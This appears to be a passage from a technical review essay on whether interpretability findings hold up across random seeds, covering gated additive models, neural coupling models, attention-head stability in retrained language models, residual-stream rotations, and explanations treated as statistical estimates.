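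The effective rank can also fail to reveal a gap in the data. Suppose two on/off inputs are both off 80% of the time, and each is on alone 10% of the time. Their correlation is only −0.11 and their effective rank is 1.98. But they are never on together, so we can't tell from the data whether a response adds the two inputs or occurs only when exactly one is on.

If the combination is rare rather than absent, analysts can give it more weight. Safaai and Sabatini keep the response to each combination fixed and weight all combinations equally. In one of their examples, a purely additive model explained 86% of the predictable variation when one combination was rare, and none after reweighting. They then applied the test to recordings from the hippocampus, choosing cases where an additive model predicted especially well. About half of the responses that had looked additive no longer clearly did.

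A low effective rank is harder to interpret than Kuskova and colleagues suggest, because it can also come from slow change within each variable. Take two past values from each of two independent series, where neighbouring values in a series have a correlation of 0.95. The effective rank is 2.10 out of a possible 4. For two identical series with no correlation over time, it is 2.00. Yet enough data could separate the two modulators only in the first case.

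The maximum is the number of variables times the number of past values, so a value of 3 may be high for one set of candidates and low for another. Anyone using the measure still has to decide what counts as low, although Kuskova and colleagues present its lack of a threshold as an advantage.

### Recovering known modulators

Kuskova and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data in which the target depended on two sources, each with its own modulator, and all four variables were independent. They trained the model from five seeds at each sample size and checked whether it ranked the correct modulator first for both sources. None of the five succeeded with 1,000 observations, four did with 5,000, and all five did with 25,000 and 100,000. The shapes of the gates remained somewhat inaccurate even with the most data.

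With 100,000 observations, the additive model without gates had a prediction error of 0.172. The gated model, an ordinary neural network and a pairwise model, which has a free function for every pair of variables, all had an error of 0.0106, close to the 0.01 that comes from noise. The pairwise model found the correct interactions in all 15 runs, and the gated model in 12. The gated model's three failures all came from the same seed, one at each of three sample sizes. The gates therefore aren't needed to find the interactions, and their main advantage is that the theorem applies to them.

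Another test, again with 25,000 observations, increased the correlation between the two modulators. Recovery became erratic at intermediate correlations and failed for all ten seeds at correlations of 0.99 and 1. The effective rank dropped from 3.00 to 1.54.

The failures at 0.99 and at 1 have different causes. At a correlation of 1, the data contain no information that distinguishes the modulators. At 0.99, the modulators still differ slightly: if each has a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. The theorem's support condition can therefore still hold, and enough observations should eventually separate them. Kuskova and colleagues' statement that collinear modulators are not merely a problem of too little data is strictly true only of exact collinearity.

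### Air, growth and stock markets

They then turned to three real datasets, for which nobody knows the correct modulators with certainty.

| Data | Source and target | Effective rank | Top-ranked modulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | Nitrogen dioxide and ozone | 4.04 to 4.12 | Temperature at all four sites |
| Beijing air | Fine and coarser particles | At most about 3 | Dew point at three of four sites |
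| Development indicators | Resource income and economic growth | 4.47 | Investment or trade openness, depending on the seed |
| Stock volatility | Pairs of stock indices | 1.49 to 1.97 | A different index for each of four targets |

The Beijing data are hourly measurements from 2013 to 2017. Temperature scored between 2 and 59 times as high as the next candidate, which agrees with what chemists know about ozone. Each site has its own measurements, so agreement between sites is better evidence than agreement between seeds on one dataset, although the sites share much of the same weather. Temperature may also partly stand in for sunlight, because ozone forms in sunlight and sunny hours tend to be warm.

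For the particles, Kuskova and colleagues expected wind speed to be the main modulator, but it came second or third. They suggest that dew point ranked high because particles absorb water from damp air, but they treat this as a finding of the model, not an established mechanism. They also note that the effective rank was above 4 wherever the model found the expected modulator and lower wherever it didn't. This is weak support for the measure, because the eight cases cover only two questions at four sites in one city. Also, in the artificial data, where the maximum was 4, the best case had an effective rank of 3.00.

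The development data cover 265 countries and other units from 1970 to 2023. Kuskova and colleagues predicted that investment would modulate the effect of income from natural resources on growth. Investment ranked first as a modulator with one seed and trade openness with another, and the slopes of the gates changed sign between seeds. The gated model also predicted slightly worse than the additive one, with an error of 1.26 against 1.19. Kuskova and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a strong interaction that the model can reliably recover. The simplest explanation may be that none of the three candidates is an important modulator, which would make their ranking arbitrary.

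The volatility data measure how much eight stock indices moved on each of 2,615 trading days. The indices' volatilities rise and fall together, with correlations of up to 0.94. Kuskova and colleagues predicted that recovery would fail on these data, and two seeds agreed on the top modulator only 44% of the time. The gated model forecast better than the additive one for only one of the four targets.

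They attribute the failure to the low effective rank, but the sample size may be enough to explain it. In the artificial data, no seed succeeded with 1,000 observations even though the modulators were independent, and 2,615 days is not much more. Volatility also changes slowly within each market, which lowers the effective rank even without correlation between markets.

They had expected the top modulator to score only slightly higher than the runner-up, but it scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high. Each copy of the model appeared to have a clear top modulator, but it often differed between copies.

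The training method may explain these large margins, because it penalises the average distance of each gate from 1. For two identical modulators with a standard normal distribution, the total penalty is 0.77 for exponents of (1, 0) and 0.79 for (0.5, 0.5). The penalty is therefore slightly smaller when one modulator has the whole effect, but it is the same for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), so the seed can determine which modulator that is. Siems and colleagues saw something similar when they trained additive networks on two identical inputs from 40 random starting points. The networks used both inputs when there was no penalty, but with a penalty on correlation between the two learned functions, each network relied on one input, and which one varied. A large margin between two modulators may therefore result from the penalty rather than the data.

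### What agreement between two seeds is worth

Kuskova and colleagues recommend repeating the fit from a second seed after training and checking whether the top modulator is the same. If both fits choose at random among $m$ candidates, they agree with probability $1/m$. With the three candidates in the development data, two meaningless rankings would pass the check a third of the time. The chance that $k$ such fits all agree is $1/m^{k-1}$, so five would pass only once in 81 times.

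The 44% for stock volatility also needs a comparison with chance, which Kuskova and colleagues don't report. If there were six candidates for each effect, random choices would agree about 17% of the time. The copies would agree more often than that, but still far too rarely to trust any single copy.

Disagreement between seeds is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the data support more than one answer. In the comparison on artificial data, one seed out of five failed at every sample size, even though the data determined the modulators. Four of the ten pairs of seeds include the one that failed, so a researcher who picked two seeds at random would have had a 40% chance of seeing them disagree. Training all five would have shown that four agreed and only one differed.

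Copies that agree can all make the same error. If sunlight is the real modulator but isn't among the candidates, every copy may choose temperature as the best substitute. The same can happen if the true interaction involves three variables and the model allows only pairs. Kuskova and colleagues accept this limit and treat agreement only as supporting evidence.

Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova used five seeds in a later study of democracy in 113 countries, *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026). They fitted the additive model without gates to 23 variables, such as literacy, the rule of law and the strength of civil society. For each seed, they kept the links most necessary for the model's forecasts. The five networks had between 59 and 84 links each. Of the 92 links that appeared at least once, 71 appeared in a majority of the networks and 49 in all five.

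They present in detail the network with 84 links, 35 of which are missing from at least one other copy. They report how often each of the main links appeared and describe the less stable ones as provisional. The effects of civil society, the rule of law and established parties on democracy appeared in all five copies, and that of national income appeared in four. Comparing only two copies would have missed this exception in six of the ten possible pairs, because both copies in those pairs have the income link.

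Links that appear in all five networks may still be unnecessary. To test a link, Coppedge and colleagues remove its contribution from the trained model and, without retraining the rest, measure how much worse the forecasts become. Suppose a model gives two identical inputs the weights 1.3 and 0.7. Removing either one harms the predictions, although a model retrained with only one would do just as well. Some pairs of variables in the democracy data have correlations of about 0.9, so the test could overstate the need for some links in all five networks.

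### When a flexible term absorbs an interaction

An interaction can also disappear into another part of the model. Siems and colleagues give the example of a forecasting model that adds a daily cycle and a weekly cycle, each made of waves. The seventh weekly wave repeats seven times a week, or every 24 hours, as does the first daily wave, so the model can divide a daily pattern between the two cycles in any way. The software's default settings avoid this overlap by allowing only three weekly waves. When Siems and colleagues allowed 400 waves in each cycle, the fit improved, but the two cycles contained large fluctuations that cancelled each other.

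Xin and Kass (2025), in *Identifying interactions across brain areas while accounting for individual-neuron dynamics*, show how a similar overlap can hide an interaction between brain areas. They model the firing rate $\lambda$ of each neuron as

$$\log\lambda(t) = \text{background}(t) + \text{coupling}(t) + \text{history}(t).$$

The coupling term is the effect of recent activity in other recorded groups of neurons, including those in the neuron's own area. The history term is the effect of the neuron's own recent firing. The background covers everything else, such as what the animal sees and how alert it is. A transformer estimates the background separately for each trial, but Xin and Kass read the interactions from the coupling term, not from attention maps.

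They tested the model on simulated recordings from two groups of 50 neurons, in which ten neurons in the first group affected ten in the second. The model recovered the coupling well when the background changed slowly. They then made the background much more flexible by raising the number of curves that compose it from 10 to 50, enlarging the transformer's summary of each trial from 4 numbers to 64, doubling the number of shared patterns and removing a penalty on rapid changes. This caused the background to absorb the coupling. The predicted firing rate was still close to the true one, so checking only the predictions would not have revealed that the interaction was missing.

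Accurate predictions require only that background and coupling have the right sum. To separate the two, Xin and Kass assume that coupling changes faster than the background. They penalise the square of $f(t+1) - 2f(t) + f(t-1)$, where $f$ is one of the patterns that make up the background. This expression is zero for a straight line and large for a sudden peak, so the penalty shifts rapid changes into the coupling term.

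A background that is too rigid causes the opposite error. In another simulation, two groups of neurons had no connection but received similar fluctuating input. When Xin and Kass removed the part of the background that varies between trials, the shared fluctuations wrongly appeared as coupling in the fitted model. Several older methods produced the same error, but the full model did not.

The simulations fit the assumption because their background changes over about 300 milliseconds, much more slowly than the coupling. In a real brain, an unrecorded area could send rapid signals to both recorded areas. A smooth background couldn't follow these signals, so the model might attribute them to coupling. Retraining from other seeds would probably not reveal the error, since every copy would make the same assumption about speed.

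In recordings from ten mice, the model estimated strong coupling from the primary visual cortex to two other visual areas, which fits the known order in which these areas process images. These two connections almost always remained the strongest when Xin and Kass varied the settings. The match with anatomy is more convincing evidence, because it doesn't depend on the model's assumption about the background.

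## GPT-style language models trained from many seeds

Researchers often explain a GPT-style model's behaviour by a circuit, a small group of attention heads and other parts that together produce it. They usually find the circuit in a single trained copy of the model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues asked whether two teams training the same model on the same data would end up with the same heads.

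The study covers 1,210 language models in 26 designs. Of these designs, 24 have 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, and one of two optimisers, with or without the feed-forward layers that normally follow attention. Each of the 24 has 50 copies trained from different random seeds, and each copy learned from 2 billion tokens of text. The other two designs are GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters, trained with each of the two optimisers. They have only five copies each, trained on 9 billion tokens.

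### Matching heads across copies

The order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head in one copy may correspond to the seventh in another. Bali and colleagues choose one copy as the anchor and compute a stability score for each of its heads:

1. They run the anchor and a second copy on the same prompt, write out each attention map as one long list of numbers, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists. This is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Attention weights are never negative, so it lies between 0 and 1.
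2. They average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. They do this for every head in the same layer of the second copy and keep the highest average.
4. They repeat the comparison with all the other copies and average the results.

With $N$ copies and a set of prompts $P$, the stability of head $h$ in anchor copy $m$ is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_{h'}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A^m_h(p),\,A^n_{h'}(p)\big).$$

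Suppose a layer has three heads, and an anchor head has average similarities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 with the heads of one copy and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 with those of another. Its stability is the average of the highest value from each copy, 0.9 and 0.7, which is 0.8.

The rows and columns of an attention map correspond to tokens, so this comparison doesn't depend on each copy's internal coordinates.

### Less agreement in the middle layers

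In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and feed-forward layers, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the end. The other deep models showed a similar dip, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network.

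Bali and colleagues also searched all layers for each head's best match. The scores rose slightly, as expected with more candidates, but the dip remained. Most best matches were still in the same layer. Middle-layer heads had their best match in a neighbouring layer more often than other heads did, so part of the instability may come from heads that reappear a layer earlier or later.

To test whether the unstable heads matter, the researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero in the anchor copy and measured the increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. In later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more than stable ones, but the correlations were small and noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 for a standard test to distinguish it from zero, so the evidence comes from the overall trend rather than from any single layer.

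A possible explanation is that many heads in GPT-style models put most of their weight on the first token of the text when they have little to add, much as BERT's heads do with the separator token. The attention maps of such heads would look the same across seeds, and removing the heads would do little harm.

Most of these results compare one anchor copy with each of the others. With 50 copies, this covers 49 of the 1,225 possible pairs. An unusual anchor would affect all 49 comparisons, so repeating the analysis with several anchors would be a useful check.

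### How high would unrelated heads score?

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret because Bali and colleagues don't report what heads with nothing in common would score. Several features of the measure could make even those heads score high.

Two heads can have high cosine similarity just because both mostly attend to the first token. Suppose that, for some token, each head puts 90% of its weight on the first token, but one puts the remaining 10% on a noun and the other on a verb. The cosine similarity of these two attention rows is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, although the heads differ in the only part that depends on the text.

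Taking the best match raises the score further. If unrelated heads had similarities that varied randomly around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 8 would average about 0.64 and the best of 16 about 0.68. This could help explain why the gap between the most and least stable layers was somewhat smaller in the models with 16 heads per layer.

Two anchor heads can also have the same best match in another copy. If the anchor has two heads that attend to the previous token and the other copy has only one, both anchor heads get a high score, and the scores don't show that the copies differ. One-to-one matching would reveal the difference. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared both kinds of matching for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from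 a large learned set. These features also differ between seeds, and the two kinds of matching gave nearly the same result. But their autoencoders had tens of thousands of features, so the results may differ more for a layer with eight heads.

Prompt length matters too. Bali and colleagues cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. They suggest that longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall, however, is a matter of arithmetic. Because of the mask, the first token can attend only to itself and the second has only two options, so any two maps agree on the first row and often resemble each other on the next few. Take a head that always attends to the first token and another that spreads its weight evenly over all the tokens so far. For $n$ tokens, their similarity is

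$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n}{n}},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The heads are equally different in both cases.

Even untrained copies of the model could get a high stability score. The initial weights in the 8-layer, 8-head model give attention logits with a standard deviation of about 0.64, which is too small to concentrate attention on a few tokens. By a rough calculation, two unrelated heads would then have a similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 on a 50-token prompt, which is at least as high as the trained heads' stability in layer 5.

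The trained heads in layer 5 may still have something in common. Training usually makes heads more selective, and two heads that concentrate on different tokens have a similarity near zero. A score of 0.70 could therefore reflect substantial agreement between two selective heads or no particular agreement between two diffuse ones. Telling these cases apart requires a baseline from equally concentrated maps.

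Bali and colleagues measured each head's commonness, its average similarity to the heads in its own layer of the same copy, which is the closest thing to a baseline in the study. Like stability, commonness was high in the early and late layers and low in the middle. So in the layers that look most stable, almost any head resembles any other, and a good match in another copy is easy to find. A stricter test would compare each head's best match in another copy with its best match among the other heads in its own layer. If the two are equally good, the match between copies provides little information about that head in particular.

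### Weight decay

Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. This count leaves out the two-layer models because a correlation between two points can only be 1 or −1. The negative correlations suggested that keeping the weights small might make the heads more stable.

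The optimiser AdamW does this through weight decay. It works like Adam, which they used for the other half of the models, but it also shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step. With their settings, the fraction was 0.0001 × 0.1, or one part in 100,000. At five sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, 2 billion tokens take about 390,000 steps. Over those steps, any part of the initial weights that training did not maintain would shrink to about 2% of its original size. Weight decay can therefore remove some of the influence of the starting point, as the small penalty on $a^2 + b^2$ does in the toy problem.

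AdamW clearly increased stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward layers and in all the models without them. In the 2- and 4-layer models with feed-forward layers, the gains were small. Perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed. For GPT-2 small, though, the two sets of runs also differed in learning rate (0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW), so weight decay may not be the only cause of the difference there.

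More even attention weights could also explain these results. Smaller query and key matrices give smaller scores, which make the weights more even, and even weights are similar regardless of which tokens the heads score highest. Suppose one head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 2. The weights are about (0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88), with a cosine similarity of 0.27. If weight decay reduces the scores to a quarter, the weights become (0.62, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.62), and the similarity rises to 0.89, even though each head still scores the same token higher as before.

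The same effect could produce the correlation with the size of the query matrices. Bali and colleagues checked that AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs, but this would happen under either explanation. Comparing how the heads rank the tokens would be more informative, because making the attention weights more even doesn't change the ranking. Weight decay is a promising remedy and easy to apply, but until someone makes this comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain is real agreement.

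### When and where a head appears

An average score for a layer doesn't show whether a particular kind of head is missing from some copies or has moved. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied one simple kind, heads that attend to the previous token, in Pythia, an open family of language models. Pythia includes copies trained from nine seeds at each of several sizes, with versions saved at different points in training. Trott analysed four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

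Trott ran the model on sentences from ten English stories and scored each head by the average attention weight that a token gives to the one before it, leaving out the first token of each sentence. A head that puts all its weight on the previous token scores 1.

Trott then plotted the score of the highest-scoring head in each copy over training. In all 36 networks, the score rose steeply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all sizes and seeds. In larger models, the score began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply, and ended higher.

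Copies of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99 between their curves. Rising curves often correlate highly, but if the heads had appeared suddenly, and one checkpoint later in one copy than in another, the correlation between the two would have been only about 0.86. Trott used 16 checkpoints, and the ones around the rise are far apart, so a copy could still have developed its head several hundred steps later than another without any visible difference.

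The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, which has six layers of four heads, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 in some copies and in layer 4 in others. Across the four model sizes, these heads tended only loosely to be in the middle layers. Stability scores that compare heads only within the same layer would count some of these copies as different, even though each has a head that does the same thing.

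Trott therefore distinguishes five ways heads from different models can correspond. They can perform the same function, occupy a similar position, emerge at a similar time in training, interact with other parts of the model in the same way, or lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights. The previous-token heads corresponded closely in timing and less well in position. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what happens when they are removed, so whether they perform the same function in every model is still unknown.

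Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did test function in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using a task with a known answer. They trained small transformers on sequences with 20 types of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unclosed bracket. In the sequence `( [ ]`, the next closing bracket must be round because the square pair is already complete.

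The models have two layers with one head each, so it is clear which heads to compare within a layer. In most copies, the second-layer head put more than 98% of its attention weight on the correct opening bracket. In harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket or deeper nesting, removing the attention link to that bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for removing a random link.

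But one copy used the first layer for this instead of the second, and was about as accurate. Sharma and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the same kind of network to match a verb to its subject in simple English sentences. In three of four copies, removing the link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth copy also passed some of the information through its first layer, and its accuracy dropped sharply only when they removed the link in both layers.

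All of these copies have to find the same bracket or subject, because there is no other reliable way to get the right answer. The task doesn't determine which layer they do this in, so the layer can depend on the seed.

### Similar copies in rotated coordinates

Heads pass information on through the residual stream, a vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was much more similar across copies than the heads were, and suggest that it may be a better place to look for circuits that all copies share. But *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) found that the residual streams of retrained copies differed so much that a tool made for one failed completely on another.

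The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. Bali and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the vectors for every pair of inputs are within each copy, then compares those similarities between copies. It never compares a vector from one copy directly with a vector from another. Rotating all the vectors of one copy by 90 degrees, as in the earlier example with tokens "a" and "b", changes every vector but none of the distances between them, so the CKA score stays the same.

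McCann compared the vectors directly in nine copies of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the first copy to reconstruct the residual stream of the others. Reconstruction was measured by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average vector. It was negative from the third layer onwards, meaning that the autoencoder did worse than guessing the average.

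McCann then looked for the rotation that best aligned the two copies. If the rows of $A_1$ and $A_n$ are the residual-stream vectors of the two copies for the same tokens, after subtracting the averages, this rotation is

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\ \lVert A_n O - A_1\rVert,$$

where $O$ can be any matrix that preserves lengths and angles. After multiplying by this one matrix, the explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99.

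The rotation was large. For a rotation in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance from the identity matrix $I$, which changes nothing, is

$$\lVert R - I\rVert^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance should be about $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. McCann measured an average of 31.99, so the coordinates of one copy give almost no information about those of another.

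This is expected, because all of a transformer's token vectors can be rotated without changing its function. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes. The random initial weights don't favour any direction either.

A tool that depends on particular directions needs the rotation before it can be used on another copy. This includes steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, for example to make its text more positive. McCann applied three steering vectors to other Pythia copies without rotating them, and they changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original copy. Whether the rotation would make them work as intended has not yet been tested.

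McCann concludes more broadly that retrained transformers compute the same function up to a rotation, but these results don't fully support that. The rotation raised the average correlation between how each autoencoder feature responded to tokens in the two copies from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, a clear improvement but still far from agreement.

A good reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a control on smaller transformers that process brackets, McCann replaced the activations with random noise that had the same mean and covariance. The autoencoder reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for the rotated vectors of other copies. An autoencoder can apparently reconstruct any vectors well if they vary in roughly the right directions, and much of the rotation's effect is to line up those directions.

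In the same small transformers, McCann measured how much the error rose when each of ten components, such as a head, was removed. The effects in one copy correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with those in the others, even after alignment. The copies may therefore represent similar information in the residual stream but differ in how much each component contributes to it, which would fit the lower agreement between heads.

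It is uncertain how much more stable the residual stream is than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine similarity of their attention maps, and a score of 0.9 on one scale need not mean the same as 0.9 on the other. Barez and colleagues note that recent studies have found conclusions from such similarity measures to be fragile.

### One copy or all copies

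Rivière and Trott (2025) make a typical claim about attention heads in *Start Making Sense(s)*, which studies how Pythia models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main release of the 14-million-parameter model, they identified two heads in layer 3 that attended from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning. One gave this word 76% of its attention weight on average. Removing the two heads made the model worse at telling the meanings apart.

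These claims describe one trained network, so they remain true of it whatever happens in a retrained copy. But there is basically no reason to expect a head in another copy to do the same job as the head with the same number in this one, as Trott points out about a similar example in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. Rivière and Trott repeated their analysis of how the heads develop for all nine seeds of the small model, which is still unusual in this kind of work.

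The evidence a claim needs depends on how much it covers:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This head attends to the previous token | Attention maps from this copy |
| This copy relies on the head | Removing the head, or the link, in this copy |
| Retrained copies have such a head | Several copies, searched in every layer |
| The head is always in the same layer | Several copies, compared layer by layer |
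| Copies rely on it in the same way | Removing it in several copies |

For previous-token heads in Pythia, the third claim has good support and the fourth is false. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction for the field as a whole between weak universality, where models learn the same algorithms, and strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They find more support for the weak version.

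The number of copies limits how general a claim can be. If all nine copies of a model have a given head, up to 28% of all possible copies could still lack it, at 95% confidence. With 50 copies, the figure is 6%. A small sample can easily miss a rare alternative, such as the bracket model that used its first layer.

As in the dispute over text classifiers, one can argue that differences between seeds don't matter to researchers who care about only one model. Trott argues that researchers will still need a way to describe how circuits differ between models, even if automated tools soon find the circuits in each new model and nobody has to generalise from old ones. Someone who monitors a particular head for safety also has to find it again whenever the developer retrains the model, and it helps to know whether to look for it by position or by behaviour.

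### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a comparison with chance. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for false positives.

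Untrained networks can produce similar results. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal vectors to predict better than chance whether a sentence was positive. The vectors contain traces of the words, and the words carry information about sentiment.

Their proposal describes an explanation by three choices. One is the set of questions that it should answer, such as what the model would predict without a certain head. Another is the kind of explanation allowed, for instance a list of heads. The last is a way to measure errors. If $q$ is a question, $q(f)$ the true answer for network $f$, and $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ gives, the quality of the explanation is its average error:

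$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(q(f),\,S_e(q))\big].$$

The best explanation has the smallest average error. If several incompatible explanations share the smallest error, the task is not identifiable, and Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them instead of picking one.

In the copy that matched verbs to subjects through both layers, removing only the second-layer link suggests that attention to the subject isn't essential, but removing both links shows that it is. Networks often have several routes to the same output, so Méloux and colleagues recommend richer experiments of this kind to distinguish between possible explanations. For methods that test only whether information is present, they recommend allowing fewer kinds of explanation.

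They list variation between seeds as one of four separate problems. The others are that no allowed explanation fits well, that several fit equally well, and that the measured quantity isn't the one the claim is about. Retraining can reveal variation between seeds but not necessarily the other three. The stability score may have the last problem. The claim is that the heads do the same thing, but their maps can be highly similar because they put weight on the first token or spread it evenly.

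Researchers can compare a finding with chance by applying the same analysis to randomised versions of the network. If the real network scores higher than all $B$ randomised ones, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. For head stability, the obvious comparison is with untrained copies, which could score surprisingly well, as the calculation for the 8-layer model suggests. Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomising only part of a network or using partly trained versions, which would give a fairer comparison when untrained heads are much less selective than trained ones.

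The proposal doesn't prevent researchers from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, but it requires them to state the choice so that readers can judge it. It also doesn't apply to exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses to test later. Some researchers would rather judge explanations by whether they are useful in practice. Méloux and colleagues sympathise with this view but point out that a test of usefulness can also mislead if nobody compares the result with chance.

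Their formal definition takes one trained network as given. The uncertainty in $L(e)$ then comes from the limited number of questions and inputs, so even a very precise estimate may describe only that copy. For a claim about a whole design, the network $f$ is itself a random draw, and the uncertainty also includes differences between retrained copies. A researcher could report, for example, that a head with a certain effect appeared in eight of nine copies, and give the range of layers where it appeared and the range of the effect.

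The two kinds of uncertainty take very different amounts of compute to measure. Researchers can test an explanation against randomised versions of a large model without retraining it, and some of these tests need only a single run of the model. Measuring variation between copies requires training the model again for each copy. The largest model in the studies of retrained language models above has 410 million parameters.
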